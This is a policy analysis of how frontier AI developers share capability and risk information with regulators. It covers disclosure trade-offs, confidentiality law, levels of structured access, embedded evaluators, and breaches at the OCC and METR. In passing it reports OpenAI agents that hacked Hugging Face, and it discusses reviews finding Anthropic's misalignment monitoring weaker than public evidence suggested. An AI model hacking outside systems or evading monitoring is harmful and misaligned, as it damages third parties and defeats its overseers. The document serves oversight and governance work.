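| Category | Benefit of disclosure | Risk | How to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
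| Capabilities | Outsiders can spot sudden jumps | Reveals research plans and may make competitors speed up | Tell regulators and auditors first, and the public after a short delay |
| Usage | Shows what an accident could affect | Reveals how the developer works | Publish a summary and share details in confidence |
| Safety mitigations | Outsiders can find weaknesses | Helps people get round the safeguards | Publish a general account and send details securely |
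| Governance | Shows whether the developer manages its risks | May embarrass the developer, and discourage it from looking for problems | Publish a summary and keep reviews confidential |

Describing how a developer trains its model to behave well will generally not reveal a specific weakness, but publishing the design of a filter that catches misuse might. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers start with four low-risk disclosures. One of them, how far in-house models differ in ability from those on sale, would be especially useful to a sector regulator that wants to know what upcoming models will be able to do. Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change.

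Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer could understate its risks if nobody can check. They think the incentive to do this is weak, because the developer's reports create a record that could later embarrass it. This seems too optimistic. The export-control order of June 2026 came after someone reported a way around one model's safeguards, so developers have a strong reason to describe their models' weaknesses cautiously.

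### Who is outside the private circle

Anthropic's Project Glasswing shows how private sharing can leave out people who need the information. At first, the companies that used Mythos to find flaws had to keep their findings inside the programme. According to Tech Brew, they had asked for confidentiality themselves. Quartz (2026) reported that in May Anthropic changed the terms to let them share findings with regulators, industry groups, open-source maintainers and the public, if they followed responsible-disclosure standards. One IT director quoted in Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Allows Glasswing Partners to Share Mythos-Based Findings* (2026) said that hoarding the findings among large technology firms had created an "untenable security imbalance".

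In the earlier calculation, if only 100 of the 1,000 firms get the private warning, about 921 are still exposed after 30 days, including all 900 that weren't warned. Attackers still have a 45% chance of having found the flaw by then. Small banks and hospitals are likely to be among the 900. Private warnings can also leak. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* notes that the partners are so large that their findings cover a meaningful part of what attackers could target in business systems.

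Foreign authorities also depend on publication. The European Systemic Risk Board relied on it for its warning about frontier models. Published results also let outsiders check a developer's statements, since a developer might exaggerate a model's abilities to win customers or play them down to avoid regulation. Epoch AI relied on published results to review Mythos. Granick (2005), in *The Price of Restricting Vulnerability Publications*, warned that limits on publication could hold back security research. Swire wrote in a 2001 draft that government agencies and companies with monopoly power tend to hide more than is good for society. A developer has something like a monopoly on facts about its unreleased models, and a regulator is a government agency, so neither should decide alone what stays secret.

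Anthropic's partial solution for flaws it hasn't published is to list a hash of each finding on its public dashboard. A hash is a code calculated from the finding's details, and nobody can practically work out the details from it. When Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the hash to check whether the company has altered them. The hash doesn't prove that a flaw is serious, and it can't reveal a finding that Anthropic never listed. A developer could do the same with its full test results, publishing the hash when it releases a model and the results some months later.

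### What to publish, delay and restrict

Developers can safely publish a model's overall scores, the thresholds it has crossed, how many flaws it has found, and how many of those flaws have fixes. They should name the model version and say whether the test network had active defenders. Regulators can publish totals for a whole sector.

AI developers should wait until a fixed date to publish details of software flaws. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows exceptions, but the team has granted only five in 12 years, so software makers know it will enforce the deadline. Soon after reporting a flaw, the team lists the maker, the product and the date of its report, and withholds the rest. Naming the product is reasonable for a web browser, in which everybody expects flaws. For a payment program that only a few banks use, the name alone could show an attacker where to point a model,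 so it would be better to follow Anthropic, which withholds the project's name until the deadline. Developers can also delay publishing facts that are only commercially sensitive, such as plans for a new model, while telling regulators straight away.

Dependency maps, the names of vulnerable banks or hospitals, and methods for getting round safeguards should go only to people who need them to reduce the danger. The public can still have a summary, and outside evaluators can say where they have redacted a report. Biological details that would help someone make a weapon should have the tightest limits and no automatic release date. Bank and power regulators have no use for these details, and a health regulator can usually prepare with a general description of what the model can do.

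## How can a regulator inspect a model and keep its secrets?

An AI developer is unlikely to show a regulator its unpublished test results if competitors or hackers could obtain them. Secrecy law can stop officials from publishing what they learn, but it doesn't protect a regulator's email from hackers. Regulators also have secrets to protect. A supervisor that tests a developer's model on a real bank's network may reveal the bank's weaknesses to the developer.

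The usual compromise is structured access, which lets an outsider examine or use a model under set limits without receiving a copy. It can range from a meeting with the company to working on site in its offices.

### What secrecy law protects

Confidential supervisory information is information that a bank regulator obtains or creates in supervision, such as an examination report. In the US it belongs to the regulator, and a bank generally can't disclose it without permission. This protection depends on a link to an institution the regulator supervises. It probably covers what a developer tells examiners inspecting it as a bank's vendor, but is less likely to cover what a developer volunteers to the Federal Reserve about a model no bank uses yet.

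The Freedom of Information Act lets anybody request a US agency's records, but some records are exempt. Exemption 4 protects any company's trade secrets and confidential business information, including those of an AI developer that no regulator supervises. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2019, the company no longer has to prove that release would seriously harm its competitive position. It must normally keep the information private, and its case is stronger if the agency promised secrecy. Exemption 8 covers material related to examinations of financial institutions. It could protect a developer's test results if examiners used them in a report on a bank, but health and energy regulators can't use it.

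Both exemptions allow an agency to withhold a record but don't require it to. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to reveal trade secrets without legal authority. Congress can still ask for the records.

In 2002 Congress created a category called protected critical infrastructure information for facts about the security of systems such as power and water. Anyone can voluntarily submit such facts to CISA, so a developer could report a flaw that its model found in a pump controller. Federal and state public records laws then don't apply to the submission, and CISA can base a warning on it if it hides the source. But regulators can't use the submission for regulatory purposes, so one that wanted to order repairs would have to learn of the flaw some other way.

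Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and others who help apply the Act to protect developers' trade secrets, including source code. They must request only the data they strictly need and delete it once they no longer need it. The Commission can share confidential information with a foreign regulator if the two have a suitable confidentiality agreement. A voluntary briefing to a bank supervisor would probably fall outside Article 78, because the supervisor wouldn't be applying the Act, so the supervisor's own secrecy rules would have to protect it. Under Britain's rules, financial regulators generally need consent to disclose confidential information that they receive in their work about anyone's business.

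A developer that isn't a supervised firm therefore has a fair amount of legal protection, though it may have to choose the right agency and form of submission to get it.

### From a briefing to a desk in the building

Suppose a bank supervisor hears that a developer is about to release a model with unusual hacking skills. The supervisor could ask for any of five kinds of access, each deeper than the one before. The costs below are rough estimates.

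| Form of access | A question it can answer | Cost to the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing | When will the model come out, and what has the developer found? | An afternoon |
| Document room | Do the developer's tests support its conclusions? | A few specialists for days or weeks |
| Queries to the model | Can the model break into a network like a bank's? | Weeks to build the test, plus computing |
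| Access with safeguards removed | What could attackers do if they got round the safeguards? | The same, plus vetted staff and secure computers |
| Staff inside the company | Does the company notice when its models misbehave? | Several people for months |

A briefing may be enough to decide whether to warn banks, but the supervisor has to take the developer's word for everything.

In a document room, outsiders can read confidential files but not take them away. The FDA's device master files work similarly, except that only the agency can read them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had about this level of access for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). It read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report and checked the redactions planned for the public version. This kind of access can also improve what the developer publishes. In May, after seeing non-public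 material, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion about models automating AI research, and it expected the company to revise the public text. The weakness of a document room is that readers see only the tests the developer chose to run.

By querying the model, the supervisor can run its own tests, but it would need to run many. If the model failed to break into a simulated bank network in ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, according to the calculation that banks use for clean test results. The simulated network should be invented, or at least disguised, because the developer may be able to see what testers send to its model. A supervisor that submitted a real bank's code could disclose confidential supervisory information.

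A commercial model may refuse to carry out attacks, so testing it can't show what someone who bypassed the refusals could do. Testers who also have a version without safeguards can measure how much the safeguards help. Sharing that version increases the developer's risk, since anyone who stole a tester's password could use the unprotected model.

None of these forms of access reveals much about how the developer behaves. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a developer's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where it uses a model. Outsiders have to see those procedures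 in operation, which usually means working inside the company.

The work takes a lot of specialists' time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, and held about fifteen interviews, to answer essentially one question, which was how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research.

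### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models before release with the developers' agreement. In a safety survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model and versions it was considering for release, and named the two government bodies among the organisations it worked with. In September 2025, Anthropic said it had given both bodies versions of its systems ranging from unprotected to fully protected, along with information about known weaknesses.

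Early access lets testers find problems while the developer can still fix them. But the version they test may be weaker than the one customers get, as apparently happened with Claude Mythos, so a bank supervisor should ask whether anyone has repeated the tests since.

The institutes mostly study what models can do, so their results don't show how many banks use a model or how quickly its developer notices incidents.

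### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic has gone furthest in letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The company said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see that material and publish reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

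A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire makes tools for studying what happens inside models. OpenAI's terms are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Its staff get six weeks with a handful of models, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months.

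| Evaluator | What the developer can remove or block | What the evaluator can say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, October review | The whole review, or any part of it | That Anthropic removed nothing |
| METR at Anthropic, November assessment | Any non-public information | That Anthropic removed information, and whether findings depended on it |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property, other non-public information, and all results on models used only in-house | What access OpenAI refused, and how the limits affected its conclusions |
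| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | How the removals affected its conclusions |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes another restriction on Apollo Research, which can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's staff unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can say so. This protects the company from an engineer's careless remark, but it may also keep accurate information out of the report.

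Under the October arrangement, Anthropic can't veto what the METR team publishes. OpenAI's evaluators also publish their own conclusions, though OpenAI can request delays. A delay could hurt a sector regulator more than a redaction would. A finding about hacking ability is most useful before the model's release, and banks could do little with it three months later. Transluce's ban on publishing results about in-house models causes a similar problem, because those models are the best guide to what will go on sale next.

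Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators employee-level access. Transluce's description of its terms supports his argument.

Most of this work concerns whether models might act against their developers' wishes. None of the announced assessments is designed to count the hospitals or banks that depend on a model. A sector regulator could use some of the findings, especially those on monitoring, but it would have to ask for that count itself.

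### What the withheld evidence changed

Outsiders with confidential access have already reached different conclusions than they would have from public documents. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, in which a model pursues aims the company didn't intend. The three METR researchers had only the internal version of Anthropic's report, so their access was closer to reading documents in a secure room than to working inside the company.

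Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to the safeguards or to training in good behaviour. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

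A regulator that had read only the public report would have reached much the same view of the overall risk but would have trusted the monitoring too much. When a developer with good monitoring reports no incidents at banks, there probably haven't been many. If the monitoring is weak, the lack of reports means much less, and the regulator should rely more on banks' own logs.

The November assessment is a second example. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean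 a figure well below two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The public still can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. That is a reason to keep the evidence from OpenAI, but a much weaker one for keeping it from a bank regulator that is legally bound to protect trade secrets. A regulator could ask to read the unredacted report, which would take a few days instead of eleven weeks. OpenAI has already accepted a similar arrangement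 for its own overseers, under which Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to relying on evaluators' verdicts at all while nobody has settled how to measure the risk of losing control of AI, because other researchers need the evidence to debate the methods. Her case is strong for loss of control but weaker for hacking tests, where the measurements are simpler and the details are more useful to criminals.

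### The break-in at the OCC

In February 2025 the OCC discovered that intruders had used an administrator's account to get into its staff's mailboxes. In April it told Congress the breach was a major incident, because the emails included highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition. Bloomberg reported that the intruders had been reading the mail since 2023 and had access to about 150,000 messages.

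Thieves took those emails even though every legal protection for confidential supervisory information applied to them. According to Bloomberg, JPMorgan Chase and BNY then sent the OCC less information electronically. Banks have to answer their supervisor, so they could change only how they delivered the answers, but an AI developer that provides information voluntarily could stop providing it.

The regulator can best protect a developer's secrets by holding fewer of them. If its staff read test results on the developer's premises and take away only their conclusions, someone who breaks into the regulator's email can steal only those conclusions. But the regulator then can't go back to the evidence a year later if the developer has withdrawn access. The two sides could agree that the developer will keep the files unchanged for a set period, and the regulator could keep a hash of the files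 to check that they haven't changed.

Evaluators face the same threat, and one that works for several developers is an attractive target because it may know all their secrets. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. In March 2026 hackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and in May they probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an opening it had left by mistake. METR (2026) believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

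### Too few experts, too close to the company

Access is of little use to a regulator whose staff can't interpret what they see. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said of the METR arrangement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Regulators are short of people with this expertise and compete for them with AI companies, which pay far more. Some regulators are also shrinking. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve told its staff that it would cut its supervision division in Washington by about 30% by the end of 2026.

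Outside evaluators have the skills but may depend on the company they inspect. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside large banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that the evaluator METR has too few staff and too many social ties to Anthropic's employees, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them.

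Gyges's strongest argument is about authority. A bank can't dismiss examiners whose questions it dislikes, and examiners can order changes, whereas METR can only publish. His doubts about METR's independence are harder to assess. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though it accepted free use of the company's models, and it stated the extent of the redactions at the top of its report, which was unflattering to Anthropic. But a company that has tolerated an evaluator's criticism for years can still withdraw access when the criticism starts to cost it money.

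Bank examiners who spend years in one bank can come to see things as its managers do, and some hope to work there. US law therefore bars a bank's senior examiners from taking a job with it for a year after they leave their agency. OpenAI's protocols also include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts. But OpenAI approves which Transluce staff may take part, whereas banks don't choose their examiners. Some screening is reasonable for security.

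A regulator that relies on a developer's voluntary cooperation would be in much the same position as METR.

### One evaluator for every sector, or one for each?

Ten sector regulators could each send their own inspectors to the five leading developers, or they could share one team of technical evaluators. Suppose each regulator wants to inspect each developer once a year, and each inspection takes 27.5 weeks of work, as METR's at Anthropic did. Working separately, the regulators would need 10 × 5 × 27.5 = 1,375 weeks of work a year, or about 30 specialists working 46 weeks each. Each developer's staff would sit for about 150 interviews a year.

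A shared team would need 5 × 27.5 = 137.5 weeks for the inspections. If each regulator then spent four weeks per developer working out what the results meant for its sector, that would add 200 weeks. The total of 337.5 weeks would require about seven people instead of 30, and each developer would give 15 interviews.

Sharing also means fewer places to break into. If each holder of the secrets independently had a 2% chance of a serious breach each year, the chance of at least one breach among ten holders in a given year would be 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. With a single holder it would be 2%, though a thief would get everything at once.

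One team can examine rival companies without passing secrets between them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and see the models' unedited reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved what non-public information it could disclose. Public bodies already share evaluators to some extent, since METR has a partnership with the UK AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office.

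Relying on one shared team could lead ten regulators to repeat the same mistake. If the team tested the wrong version of a model or overlooked a way round its safeguards, nobody else would have checked. A general team may also know too little about each sector to ask the right questions. It might prove that a model can get into a plant's control room network without realising that a mechanical valve prevents any damage, or it might not know that a hospital can't wait a day for a repair. And a team that belonged to one government would be of limited use to the others if that government kept the results to itself.

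Separate access makes more sense when the question concerns one product. The FDA needs to know how a particular model affects a diagnostic device, and its reviewers can judge that better than a hacking expert could.

The facts about a model's hacking ability, safeguards and monitoring are mostly the same for every sector, so regulators should share a team of evaluators if they can add their own tests and occasionally pay someone else to repeat the work. The regulators should keep the names of banks and hospitals that depend on the model to themselves, since the evaluators don't need them for testing. The evaluators should keep the methods of attack, which regulators don't need to prepare their sectors. A thief who broke into either would then get the names or the methods, but not both.
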